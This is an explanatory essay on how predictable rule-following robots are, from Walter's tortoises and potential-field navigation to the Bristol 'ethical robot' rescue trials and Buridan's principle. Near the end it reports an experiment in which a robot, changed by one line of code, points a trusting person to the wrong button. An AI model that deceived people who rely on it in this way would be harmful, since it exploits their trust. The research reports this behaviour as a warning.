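# How predictable are robots that follow fixed rules? Varied environments, human reactions and many robots together

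## What a fixed rule is, and what it means to predict a robot

A robot is predictable to the degree that people can know in advance what it will do. Robots that follow fixed rules at every step still surprise the people who wrote those rules. Roboticists have faced this problem since they built the first small mobile machines in the late 1940s, and it now affects vehicles on public roads.

### The rule and the loop

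A fixed behavioural rule is a function. Its inputs are the robot's current sensor readings *s* and the contents *m* of a finite memory. Its outputs are an action *a* and the new contents of the memory, *m′*:

(*a*, *m′*) = *f*(*s*, *m*)

"Fixed" means that *f* stays the same while the robot is in use. The sensor readings do change, and partly because of what the robot itself has just done. If *x* stands for the state of the world, including the robot's own position, then a second function gives the state that follows:

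*x′* = *g*(*x*, *a*, *w*)

*w* stands for everything outside the robot's control, such as a slipping wheel or a person who steps forward. The new state determines the next sensor reading, which determines the next action, in a cycle that engineers call a closed loop. The robot's makers write *f* but usually have little control over *g*.

A robot with a bumper and no memory stands on the tiled floor of a square room. While the bumper is free, the robot rolls forward one tile at a time. When the bumper touches something, the robot makes a quarter turn to the left. In an empty room, it soon reaches a wall and then circles the room anticlockwise along the walls, although its rule contains nothing about circles or walls. Now someone pushes a box against the middle of the north wall. The robot, heading west along that wall, touches the box, turns left, crosses the room to the south wall, turns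 left again and heads east. From then on, it circles only the part of the room east of the box.

Nothing in the definition limits the size of *f*. A driving program may be a neural network, a mass of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusted and that nobody chose by hand. If its makers freeze the weights before release, the network is a fixed rule in the same sense as the bumper robot's: equal readings and equal memory give equal actions. (Strictly, a robot that goes on learning in use also follows a fixed rule, namely its learning algorithm, with the weights as memory. The term is more useful if it leaves that case out.)

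The size of a rule does affect how well a person who knows it can explain and predict a robot's behaviour. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, considered networks that sort patterns, such as handwriting recognisers. They wrote that someone who knows every connection and weight still cannot fully explain the network's response to a new input, or predict it without doing the exact computation. Amanda Prorok, a Cambridge roboticist who trains groups of robots with such networks, says in Ingenia's *Engineering swarm robotics* that larger models are harder to interpret, and that engineers can verify and certify less of what these models do.

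### Three meanings of "predictable"

In the narrowest sense, a robot is predictable if someone can work out its next action from its rule, its sensor readings and its memory. A person can do this at a glance for the bumper robot, while for a frozen network a computer can calculate the action. In both cases the observer needs to know the robot's current readings and memory, which are often impossible to tell from across a room.

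People more often mean that they can forecast the robot's path, such as where it will be in a minute or an hour. That requires *g* as well as *f*, and an accurate starting point, and small errors add up. Suppose the bumper robot's motor turns it by 92 degrees instead of 90. Its next action is never in doubt, but after ten turns its heading is 20 degrees off, and a straight run of five metres ends about 1.7 metres to the side of the forecast.

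Regulators and insurers usually care instead about a guarantee, which is an assurance that a safety property holds in every situation of a stated class. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as the robot touching a person. For a vehicle, the class is normally its operating conditions (engineers say "operational design domain"), which are the roads, weather, people and tasks for which its designers made the rules. Verification means proving that the property holds, as opposed to testing for it.

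Having one of these does not mean having the others. If the bumper robot turns exactly and the room is empty, anyone can forecast its path a year ahead. But in rooms where people walk about, there is no guarantee that it never touches them. It will touch anyone who stands in its way, because it turns only when it touches something. The rule alone does guarantee that the robot never drives forward while its bumper registers contact, in any room, including those where nobody could forecast its path. A guarantee can hold even when nobody can understand the rule. For example, a governor that limits a cart to walking pace does so whatever network steers the cart.

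### From Asimov's laws to Braitenberg's vehicles

The best-known fixed rules for robots are the three laws from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which rank a robot's duties. In the wording reproduced in Schools Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007), a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

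Asimov (1942) first set the laws out explicitly in *Runaround*, a story in which they go wrong. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, and it does not come back. A passage quoted by Coyne (2015), in *The hermeneutical intractability of Asimov's three laws of robotics*, describes the laws as opposing forces: danger sets up a potential that turns the robot back, and an order sets up a counter-potential that drives it on. Speedy's third law is unusually strong, and there is toxic gas near the selenium. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* explains that the threat recedes when Speedy retreats, so the order takes over again and sends it back towards the gas. Speedy goes round in circles until the engineers put their own lives at risk, which brings the first law into play.

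Speedy breaks no law, and circles because of both the laws and the location of the gas. The story is weak evidence about real machines, since an author who needs a plot will arrange for a failure. Clarke, in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, calls the laws primarily a literary device, with enough inconsistency, ambiguity and uncertainty to supply the conflicts for a great many stories. But the mechanism in *Runaround*, a pull and a push whose balance shifts with distance, appeared in working hardware seven years later.

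William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed his first two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, to the press in 1949. He wanted to find out whether rich behaviour might come from how a few elements are connected rather than from how many there are, so he gave each robot only two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two amplifying valves and two motors. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) gives the robots' rule, which fits in a small table.

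| Condition | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | half speed | full speed |
| Moderate light | full speed | off |
| Bright light | full speed | half speed |
| Contact, or a steep slope | alternates between half and full | alternates between full and half |

The steering motor turned the front wheel and the photocell together, so in the dark the tortoise moved in loops while the cell swept the horizon. A moderate light stopped the sweep and sent the machine forward. Close to a bright lamp, the steering started again and the machine veered off. Between two equal lamps, the sweeping cell detected one before the other, so the machine did not get stuck. It went to the first lamp and then, if the light became too bright, moved off towards the second. Walter counted this as "free will" in the sense of unpredictability, though notes from about 1960 describe the system as mechanically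 quite simple and deterministic.

The closed loop is easiest to see in what Walter called the mirror dance, in which a mirror formed part of the loop. The machine had a small headlamp that was lit only while the steering motor ran. In front of the mirror, the reflected light reached the photocell and stopped the steering, which put the lamp out. Darkness restarted the steering and lit the lamp again, so the machine flickered and jigged.

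Someone who had memorized the table could still get a tortoise's next move wrong, because the move also depended on two conditions that were not visible from outside. For about a second after a collision, the circuit kept oscillating and the tortoise did not respond to lights. As the batteries ran down, the amplifiers weakened, and the tortoise ran right up to a lamp that had repelled it when it was freshly charged.

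We are less certain about how much of this the tortoises really did than about their circuit. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) examines the surviving time-exposure photographs, in which candles on the machines' backs trace their paths. Holland concluded that much of the evidence supports Walter's account, but several famous episodes look doubtful. In the mirror photograph, the candle is far brighter than the headlamp, and the track looks more like repeated approaches and bumps than a dance. In the picture with two lamps (actually candles), the second half of one long run doesn't head towards any light that could explain it. The records also leave a problem for prediction, because even with the circuit diagram, Walter's notes and the tracks, Holland could not tell whether a tortoise that circled a lamp had veered away from the brightness or had merely lost its aim.

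Herbert Simon made the general point behind such cases, and mentioned Walter's machine in doing so. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home lies but deals with each pebble and slope only as it meets them, so its track is irregular and hard to describe. Simon proposed that the ant, as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that its behaviour looks complex largely because its environment is complex. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, to be judged by whether simple properties account for the behaviour. He also expected that another small creature with the same home might well take a very similar path. If he is right, a good map of the beach may help more in predicting the path than details about the ant.

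In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines. One of the simplest has a light sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the vehicle swerves away. If the wires are crossed, the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeds up and hits it. Braitenberg remarked that onlookers would call the first vehicle cowardly and the second aggressive. With wiring this simple, one can prove which way the vehicle's heading will settle by knowing only how the light falls off with distance. If motor speed instead rises with the light up to a peak and then falls, the vehicle's paths become so varied that one has to run it to find out where it will go. In a review of the book, Cosma Shalizi highlights Braitenberg's law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", which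 says that it is easier to design a mechanism than to work one out from the behaviour it produces. A pedestrian facing an unfamiliar robot has to work out the mechanism from the behaviour.

### Surprise in people who know the rules

Most of Walter's visitors had never seen the circuit. A harder case is the observer who knows the whole design and is surprised anyway, and Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made this the criterion for "emergence", a word they thought their colleagues used too freely. Their test has three clauses:

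- *Design*: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language, L1.
- *Observation*: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the overall behaviour of the running system in another language, L2.
- *Surprise*: the causal link from L1 to L2 is not obvious to the observer.

Langton's ant, a simulated creature that moves one cell at a time on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. It paints a white cell black and turns right, or paints a black cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, it comes to build a "highway", a repeating strip that continues indefinitely in one direction. A wall-following robot fails the test. Its program contains only obstacle avoidance and wall seeking, but anyone who knows those two behaviours can easily deduce that the robot will follow walls.

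The programmer Craig Reynolds was also surprised by his simulated birds, which followed three steering rules: keep clear of neighbours, match their heading and stay near them. He told Ingenia that he had not been sure the rules would be enough to produce flocking, and that the unpredictable motion pleased him. Ronald and colleagues thought that his flock was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but might no longer be one, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar.

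A verdict that expires in this way depends on the observers as well as the system. Langton's ant has no people or slipping wheels in its world, and anyone can work out its every move exactly. Its highway is surprising yet fully computable, so surprise is a poor guide to whether a forecast is possible. In robotics, "emergent behaviour" often more simply means a pattern in a group of robots that is not in any single robot's rule, whether or not the pattern surprises anyone.

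The emergence test has a practical use for engineers. Ronald and Sipper compare two imaginary products. A mail cart follows a painted line through an office, and the engineer who lays the track can meet the client's wishes with geometry and experience. A cleaning robot gets its program from simulated evolution and removes 72% of the litter it finds, but its designer cannot explain its odd trajectories in terms of sensors and motors. They argue that any technology that passes the emergence test should have its testing stringently reviewed before it goes on sale. That seems right, but a figure like 72% is an average over the litter in the trials. An engineer cannot use it to predict the robot's path or to guarantee its performance in an office with a different floor.

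The mail cart is predictable largely because its engineer controls so much of *g*: the track, the floor and the width of the corridors. For most robots, engineers control less of it. The surroundings may differ from the ones the designers had in mind. People react to a robot, and some of them learn its rule and take advantage of it. When robots work near each other, each is part of the others' surroundings and responds to them. Even when engineers have written down both the rule and the class of situations exactly, there are limits to what they can check, because some questions about what a program will ever do are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can always answer them correctly.

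## One robot in different rooms

A box against one wall permanently changed the bumper robot's path, although its rule stayed the same. A room can also affect how far ahead anyone can forecast a path. In some rooms, two robots that start a centimetre apart end up on the same track, while in others they soon follow unrelated paths. The usual measure of this is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which paths with nearly identical starting points diverge.

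### Measuring the drift

If *E*₀ is the small gap between two starts and λ is the exponent, then the gap after a time *t* is roughly

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ exp(λ*t*)

A positive λ means that the gap grows by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and a negative λ means that it shrinks. Real gaps grow unevenly, so the exact definition takes an average over many steps:

λ = lim (*n* → ∞) lim (*E*₀ → 0) (1/*n*) Σ log |*Eₖ* / *Eₖ*₋₁|, summed from *k* = 1 to *n*

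Here *Eₖ* is the gap after *k* steps, so each term is the logarithm of the factor by which the gap grew in one step. The starting gap must be vanishingly small because a gap cannot grow larger than the room. A deterministic system with a positive exponent is called chaotic.

Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, estimated the exponent for a real wheeled research robot, the Pioneer II. They put it in a square pen with smooth, light-coloured walls and logged its position four times a second with an overhead camera. One program made the robot follow the wall, and another made it cross the pen like a billiard ball, turning away from anything in its path. They ran the billiard program twice more, first with an obstruction in the middle of the pen and then with the obstruction off centre.

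The paper gives no forecast times in seconds, but they follow from the formula. An initial error of *E*₀ grows to the largest tolerable error, *E*₁, after (1/λ) ln(*E*₁/*E*₀) seconds. The times in the last column of the table are for an observer who knows the starting position to within one centimetre and regards the forecast as useless once it is off by half a metre.

| Program | Pen | Time logged | Exponent (per second) | Forecast lasts about |
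|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall following | empty | 54 min | 0.1 | 39 s |
| Billiard ball | empty | 109 min | 0.3 | 13 s |
| Billiard ball | central obstruction | 125 min | 0.3 | 13 s |
| Billiard ball | off-centre obstruction | 136 min | 0.3 | 13 s |

Better measurement buys little extra time. An observer who knew the billiard robot's starting position to the millimetre would gain less than eight seconds.

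These times are rough. *Local optimal prediction exploiting strangeness* warns against reading a prediction horizon off the largest exponent, because errors grow at different speeds in different states. The billiard robot is probably an example, because two nearly parallel runs separate slowly across open floor but can separate quickly when the robot turns at a wall. The exponents also include the effects of the robot's imperfections. Nehmzow and Walker expected wall following to have an exponent close to zero in ideal conditions, such as a simulation, because the wall keeps bringing the robot back to the same track. Much of the 0.1 may therefore come from the wheels, the sensors and the camera. If the billiard program drew random numbers, which the paper doesn't specify, part of the 0.3 comes from those.

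Nehmzow and Walker concluded that the robot's behaviour seemed to depend far more on the program than on the environment, because changing the program tripled the exponent and changing the pen did not affect it. This was a hopeful conclusion, since engineers control the program but often not the environment. It is hard to reconcile with Simon's ant, whose winding track he attributed mostly to the beach. But three versions of one square pen are a narrow range of environments, and the exponent measures how fast paths separate, not where they go. An obstruction in the middle of a pen changes where a robot can go. Nehmzow and Walker wrote that the results needed further consolidation, and proposed running both programs in a pen of another shape to see whether the exponents stayed at 0.1 and 0.3.

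### A bounce that corrects errors and a bounce that magnifies them

In a simpler case, school trigonometry is enough to work out the effect of the room. *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (2020), a paper on moving small objects by letting simple robots bump into them, distinguishes several rules for bouncing off a wall. Under a relative rule, the robot turns through a set angle from its previous heading. The bumper robot follows this kind of rule, which is why its two-degree turning errors added up. Under a fixed rule, the robot leaves every wall at the same angle to that wall, however it arrived, so each bounce removes the earlier error in heading and leaves only the error in position.

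Suppose a robot follows a fixed rule and leaves each wall at an angle *t*, always heading round the pen in the same direction. It starts at a distance *d* from the corner ahead, where two walls meet at an angle *c*, and strikes the adjacent wall at a distance *d′* beyond that corner. The start, the corner and the point of impact form a triangle, and the law of sines gives

*d′* = *d* × sin *t* / sin(*t* + *c*)

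Each bounce multiplies any error in *d* by the same factor. In a square pen, *c* is 90 degrees, and at *t* = 40 degrees the factor is 0.84, so a starting error of ten centimetres shrinks to less than two after ten bounces. Wherever the robot starts, it settles into one tilted square loop, which mathematicians call a limit cycle because nearby paths close in on it. If an imprecise motor adds a new error of up to one centimetre at every bounce, these errors add up to less than about six centimetres because the older ones keep shrinking.

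In a regular hexagon, *c* is 120 degrees and the same 40-degree rule gives a factor of 1.88. If each wall is one metre long, a robot that leaves the first wall 34.7 centimetres before the corner will strike all six walls in turn forever. If it starts one centimetre off, it is nearly two centimetres off after one bounce, three and a half after two, and more than twenty after five.

The factor of 1.88 holds only while the robot hits the adjacent wall. In the square, it always does at this angle, because 0.84*d* can never exceed the length of a wall. In the hexagon, it does so only if it leaves from within about 53 centimetres of the corner ahead. From further back, it hits the wall after the adjacent one. If extended, the wall it leaves and the wall it hits would meet at 60 degrees, so the factor for that bounce is sin 40° / sin 100°, or 0.65, and errors shrink again. The robot then continues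 to miss every second wall and settles into a triangular loop.

There are two such triangles, and even a small starting error can change which one the robot ends up on. If the walls are numbered 1 to 6 in the order the robot meets them, a robot that leaves wall 1 one centimetre too far from the corner finishes on walls 1, 3 and 5, while one that leaves a centimetre too close finishes on walls 2, 4 and 6. An observer who cannot measure to the centimetre can predict the first few bounces and that the robot will settle on a triangle, but not which triangle. The long-run exponent is negative for nearly every start because the robot eventually stays on a stable triangle. Because this exponent is a long-run average, it does not show the sensitivity of the early bounces, which determine the triangle.

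So the same rule can have a stable loop in one room and an unstable one in another. Engineers can use the stable loops. *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* proposes designing very simple robots around such loops, called limit cycles, so that geometry replaces some of the sensing and computation the robots would otherwise need. The paper analyses idealised, deterministic robots and treats the robustness of the cycles as the key to extending the approach to less idealised ones.

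*Guaranteed Escape for a Bouncing Robot in Pipe Chains* (2026) is about whether a robot bouncing through straight pipe segments joined at right angles ever gets out. At 45 degrees, it always gets out in a single pass. It also always gets out if the slope of its path is an irrational number, one that no fraction equals. For rational slopes, an algorithm can determine whether it will. The guarantee for irrational slopes is strict, but a builder would struggle to use it, since rational and irrational slopes lie arbitrarily close together and no instrument can tell them apart. The paper's theorem about pipes with a circular joint is more practical, because the robot always leaves them and a builder can therefore guarantee escape by choosing such a pipe.

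### Pull and push

Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle with crossed wires can also be chaotic. In *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, Rano proved that it moves like a mass in a potential well, roughly like a ball rolling in a bowl whose shape depends on the light. Some engineers make robots chaotic on purpose. The paper describes an earlier wheeled robot that used a chaotic equation from fluid dynamics to steer and covered its work area better than robots that steered randomly.

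In ordinary navigation, engineers usually want the robot to roll to a chosen place, and they can design the bowl themselves. The idea of imaginary forces acting on a robot dates from the early 1980s. The goal pulls, the obstacles push, and the robot heads in the direction of the total force. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, set out the version they had built at the University of Michigan. Their robot kept a map of ten-centimetre cells, each with a number *C* for its confidence that something was there. Every occupied cell within a square window of 33 by 33 cells pushed the robot away, and the target pulled with constant strength:

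push from one cell = *F*ᵣ *W*² *C* / *d*², directed away from the cell

pull from the target = *F*ₜ, directed towards the target

*W* is the robot's width, *d* is its distance from the cell, and *F*ᵣ and *F*ₜ are constants that the engineers choose. The robot adds up all the forces and steers in the direction of the sum.

The forces can cancel at a point short of the goal. Suppose two posts stand two metres apart and the goal lies far beyond the gap between them. Each post pushes with a strength of 1/*d*², where *d* is its distance from the robot, and the goal pulls with a strength of 0.71. One metre short of the gap, the robot is 1.41 metres from each post. Each post pushes with a strength of 0.5, of which 0.35 acts straight back, so together they cancel the pull. A small step in any direction produces a force that returns the robot to the same point, so it never goes through the gap, even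 though the gap is wide enough.

Koren and Borenstein reported this failure at doorways. They also described the better-known trap, a dead end such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle, where the robot keeps repeating the same movements. They thought the problem of traps could be solved, and their own solution was a second program that detected a trap and then planned a new route from the map.

They were more worried about oscillation, which they studied on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. For these runs they switched off its ultrasonic sensors and entered the obstacles into its map by hand, so that faulty readings could not cause the oscillation. CARMEL drove smoothly along a wide corridor and adjusted its path where one wall jutted out. In a narrow corridor, the same disturbance made it swing from side to side until it collided with something.

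The swinging comes from delay. Close to a wall, a small change in distance causes a large change in the push, but a heavy robot takes time to turn. By the time it has responded, it has gone too far, and it then gets a strong push from the other side. Koren and Borenstein gave a condition for a stable run down a corridor, which for their inverse-square push is

*L*³ > 4 *W*² *V* (*T* + *τ*) *f*

*V* is the speed, *T* the interval between updates, *τ* the steering motor's response time and *f* the ratio of the push constant to the pull constant. They give no derivation, but we get the same inequality by working out the forces near the centre line, with *L* as the distance from that line to either wall. For CARMEL they used *T* = 0.065 seconds, *τ* = 0.3 seconds and *f* = 0.8. If we take *W* as 0.8 metres, the diameter of its ring of sensors, the robot needs about 0.84 metres on each side of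 the centre line at full speed and 0.67 metres at half speed. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a robot using the same rule for choosing a direction would therefore run steadily at half speed but start to swing at full speed.

A trial at low speed is therefore poor evidence about a fast robot. Koren and Borenstein complained that most of their colleagues worked in simulation and that others used robots too slow to reveal the problem. They abandoned potential fields for a method that produced smooth motion on the same hardware with the same update interval.

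### Where a smooth rule has to stall

Better formulas can remove the trap between the posts, but no smooth formula can remove every stalling point. Suppose a rubber band lies on the floor around an obstacle, with a robot starting at every point of the band. Because the robots follow a smooth rule, neighbours move off in nearly the same direction and the band stretches or shrinks with them but never breaks. If every robot reached the goal, the band would shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle. A band around an obstacle can't do that, so at least one robot must end up somewhere else.

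A counting rule from topology gives the number of such places. Think of the forces as the slopes of a landscape, so that the robot always moves downhill. Suppose the floor is a disc with *M* separate round obstacles, the landscape is highest along every wall, and every level spot is a simple one: a valley bottom, a peak or a saddle, which is shaped like a mountain pass. Then

valley bottoms − saddles + peaks = 1 − *M*

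If the goal is the only valley bottom, there are at least *M* saddles, one for each obstacle, where the robot can stall short of the goal.

Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon, then at Yale, accepted this limit and looked for the best landscape within it. *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (1987) argued that landscapes with a single valley bottom should exist even among arbitrary fixed obstacles in a plane. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, constructed them for round obstacles. Their landscape, which they called a navigation function, has the height

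*φ* = *D*² / (*D*²ᵏ + *β*)^(1/*k*)

where *D* is the distance to the goal and *β* is a product with one factor for each wall. The factor for an obstacle is the squared distance from its centre minus its squared radius, which falls to zero as the robot touches it. The outer wall has a similar factor. The height is therefore 0 at the goal and 1 along every wall, and a robot that moves downhill cannot hit anything.

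Making the whole number *k* large enough removes the traps. As *k* increases, the pull of the goal dominates over most of the floor, and the stalling points move towards the edges of the obstacles. Close to an edge, the ground slopes down to the sides, so a stalling point there cannot be a valley bottom. Rimon and Koditschek proved that for any such arrangement of separate round obstacles, there is a value of *k* above which the goal is the only valley bottom.

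The remaining stalling points, called saddles, are unstable. A robot behind an obstacle can stop at one only if it starts on a curve that leads there, and the slightest displacement sends it round one side of the obstacle or the other. In the plane, these curves have no area, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting on one. Mathematicians say that the robot reaches the goal from "almost every" starting point.

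The proof needs perfect information about the obstacles, whereas CARMEL used only the part of its map within about a metre and a half in each direction and added up the forces there. The proof also assumes that the robot is a point and that the slope drives its motors directly, so it does not cover CARMEL's delays. The obstacles need not be round. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, showed that the landscape carries over to any space that one can smoothly deform into a floor with round obstacles. This includes a floor with a U-shaped obstacle, if its corners are rounded. The trap inside the U therefore comes from the way the forces are added, and a suitable landscape has no such trap. Finding the deformation is difficult, however, and in 1988 the two had called this route "presently impracticable".

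Later researchers relaxed the requirement for a complete map. *Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions* (2021) allows for limited sensing and for obstacles that appear during a run. It also addresses a practical problem that isn't apparent from the phrase "almost every". The ground near a saddle is nearly level, so a robot whose speed depends on the slope can spend a long time there without being stuck. The 2021 controller keeps the robot moving near saddles.

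Even with a perfect navigation function, part of the path stays hard to forecast. Two robots that start a millimetre apart on either side of the dividing curve travel together to the saddle and then separate exponentially, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right. The theorem guarantees only that both will arrive without hitting anything, but which side a robot takes might matter a good deal to someone standing beside the obstacle.

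The engineers could add a switch to the rule, such as "pass every obstacle on the left". Rimon and Koditschek preferred to avoid such branching, and expected closed formulas to make robots easier to verify in complicated surroundings. A switch can remove the point where the robot stalls, but a dividing line remains between positions that lead to different routes. A robot that barely clears the obstacle on the right drives straight on, while one slightly further to the left turns and goes all the way round the other side.

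## A rescue robot that could not choose between two people

A robot near the dividing line between two routes may keep crossing the line until it is too late to take either. This happened in a 2014 experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, in which a small wheeled robot was supposed to keep other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) called the rescuer A, after Asimov, and the stand-ins H and H2.

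### The selection rule

Before A moves, a program that Winfield and his co-authors call a consequence engine simulates each of A's possible actions and estimates what would happen to everyone nearby. In their worked example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions. The program scores the danger of each predicted outcome separately for the robot and the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

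| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls in |

The rule then compares the person's scores. If they are all equal, no action makes a difference to her, and the robot picks one that is safe for itself. This includes the case in which she falls whatever the robot does, so a robot that is too late to help her acts only for its own safety. If the scores differ, the robot picks the action with the lowest score for her, whatever its own score. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her.

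For the real robots, the hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, and the simulation ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The real robots needed more than four actions, so every half second the simulation tested about 30, each a move to one point on a grid, and looked ten seconds ahead for each. One scoring function favoured points near A's goal. If H was heading into the hole in the simulation, a stronger function favoured points near H.

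H drove straight ahead and turned away from anything close to it, but could not sense the hole. A could therefore save H by getting in its way. When only one person was in danger, this worked in every run.

### Two people in danger

The researchers then added H2 and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield (2014), a blog post with the same title as the paper. The paper reports the same results as percentages, with at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%.

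Winfield wrote that A clearly had time to save one stand-in in each of the 14 failures. In the videos, A started towards one, then turned towards the other and lost time. He wrote that the robot "dithers" and changes its mind, but later conceded to a reader that this description was too anthropomorphic.

If A can reach only one of the two, the selection rule cannot separate the options, because going to H gives danger scores of 4 and 10, and going to H2 gives 10 and 4. The paper does not give a formula for the rescue function, but the goal function was directly proportional to distance. If the rescue function has the same form, a point's score when both stand-ins are in danger depends on the sum of its distances from them. That sum is the same everywhere on the straight line between them, so the function draws A towards the line but favours neither end.

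Small differences then determine where A goes, and they change from one half second to the next. The controller keeps no record of its earlier choice (the memory *m* is empty), so each decision depends only on the latest positions. A covers at most ten centimetres a second. If it moves the wrong way for half a second, it loses a full second because it has to come back, and meanwhile the stand-ins move seven centimetres closer to the hole. In one run that the paper shows in stills, about five seconds passed between the first sign of danger and A missing its chance, which is enough time for nine or ten new decisions.

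The successes came from noise, since no two runs started in exactly the same way. Sometimes the simulation showed danger to one stand-in slightly earlier than to the other, and A was already heading toward the first when the second danger appeared.

A commitment rule would make the robot remember its choice and keep going to the same person until she is safe or lost, unless the other person's danger exceeds hers by a set margin. This would probably have turned most of the 14 failures into single rescues, although nobody tested it in these trials. The robot could still rescue both people, since the commitment ends when the first is safe.

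A robot that commits to one person responds more slowly to new information. If that person turns away from the hole on her own, the robot may follow her for too long. Winfield and his co-authors found that constantly rerunning the simulation helped in the trial with one person. The simulation assumed that H drove in a straight line, which it did not, and each new run corrected the error. But A could keep that benefit by committing to a person and still recalculating its path to her every half second.

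The researchers deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a reasonable division of labour, but without a rule, A often saved nobody. It is hard to think of an ethical view on which this is better than tossing a coin and sticking to the outcome. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had given his later robots such a random element in the novel *The Robots of Dawn*.

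### Checking the rule, and reversing it

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a version of the decision procedure rebuilt so that a model checker could examine it. A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system. This requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and at each step each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

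They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a person never fell in if the robot had registered both that she was in danger and that it had a safe path to her. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One person never fell in, but the other fell in with a probability of about 72%.

This gap came from how the program chose among safe actions, which had nothing to do with ethics. It picked the action that brought the robot closest to its goal, so the robot always went to the same far corner first. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person. Dennis and her co-authors stress that the 72% figure describes this grid, not the real robots. But the result shows that a program can consistently favour one person even though nobody wrote a preference into it.

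They then tested the procedure without a grid, giving it four abstract actions with every possible combination of predicted outcomes. There were four possible outcomes for each action and 65,536 cases in total. In every case, the program chose an action that would leave a person in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

A hesitating robot can satisfy this property at every step. If it can save only one of two people, every action leaves somebody in the hole, so each change of direction is a permitted choice. Because the property covers only single decisions, it does not rule out a failure that comes from the sequence. Dennis and her co-authors also acknowledge that their procedure simulates one action at a time, so it cannot avoid an action that leads to a situation with only bad options.

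The ethical part of such a program can also be very small. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, to play a guessing game. One stood in for a person who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was right. The other knew, and could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. About once a second, its program predicted where both of them would end up and gave each a score:

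*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the final distance from the wrong button, so the score is close to 0 at that button and close to 1 far away from it. One line of code determined what the robot did with these scores:

| Quantity that the robot maximised | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| the person's score | pointed to the right button when the person was heading for the wrong one |
| its own score | went to the right button itself, whatever the person did |
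| minus the person's score | pointed to the wrong button when the person was heading for the right one |

An engineer who has read that line can predict all three robots equally well, but the person in the game cannot tell the helpful robot from the harmful one until she learns whether she has won, because both either stay still or point to the button she is not heading for. The harmful robot depends on her trust, since its program assumes that she goes wherever it points. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation is needed.

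### Buridan's principle

A better program could have saved more of the stand-ins, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave a general reason to doubt that any program could have avoided the failures altogether. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), he argued that if a choice between separate options depends on a continuously varying quantity, no mechanism can be guaranteed to make it within a fixed time. The name comes from the philosopher Jean Buridan and the old puzzle of an ass that starves between two equally distant bales of hay.

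The bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and *Aₜ*(*x*) is the position at time *t* of an ass that started at *x*. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so *Aₜ*(0) = 0 and *Aₜ*(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical mechanisms are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the starting position makes only a small change in the position at time *t*. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between. Some starting position therefore leaves the ass halfway between the bales at time *t*, and a small range of starting positions around it also leaves the ass short of both. This is true for every *t*, including times long enough for the ass to starve.

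The range of starting positions from which the ass has not yet reached a bale may be tiny. Suppose the ass drifts towards the nearer bale, and its distance from the midpoint doubles every second. After *t* seconds, the share of starting positions from which it has not arrived is 2⁻ᵗ. This share is about one in a thousand after ten seconds and one in a million after twenty, but it never reaches zero.

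People often suggest a default rule. For example, a driver at a railway crossing could stop whenever he is unsure whether he can get across before the train. Lamport replied that the driver must then decide whether he is unsure, which is again a choice between two options based on a continuous quantity. Random vibration doesn't remove the problem either. It makes deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge practically impossible, but it can push a falling ball back onto the edge as easily as off it.

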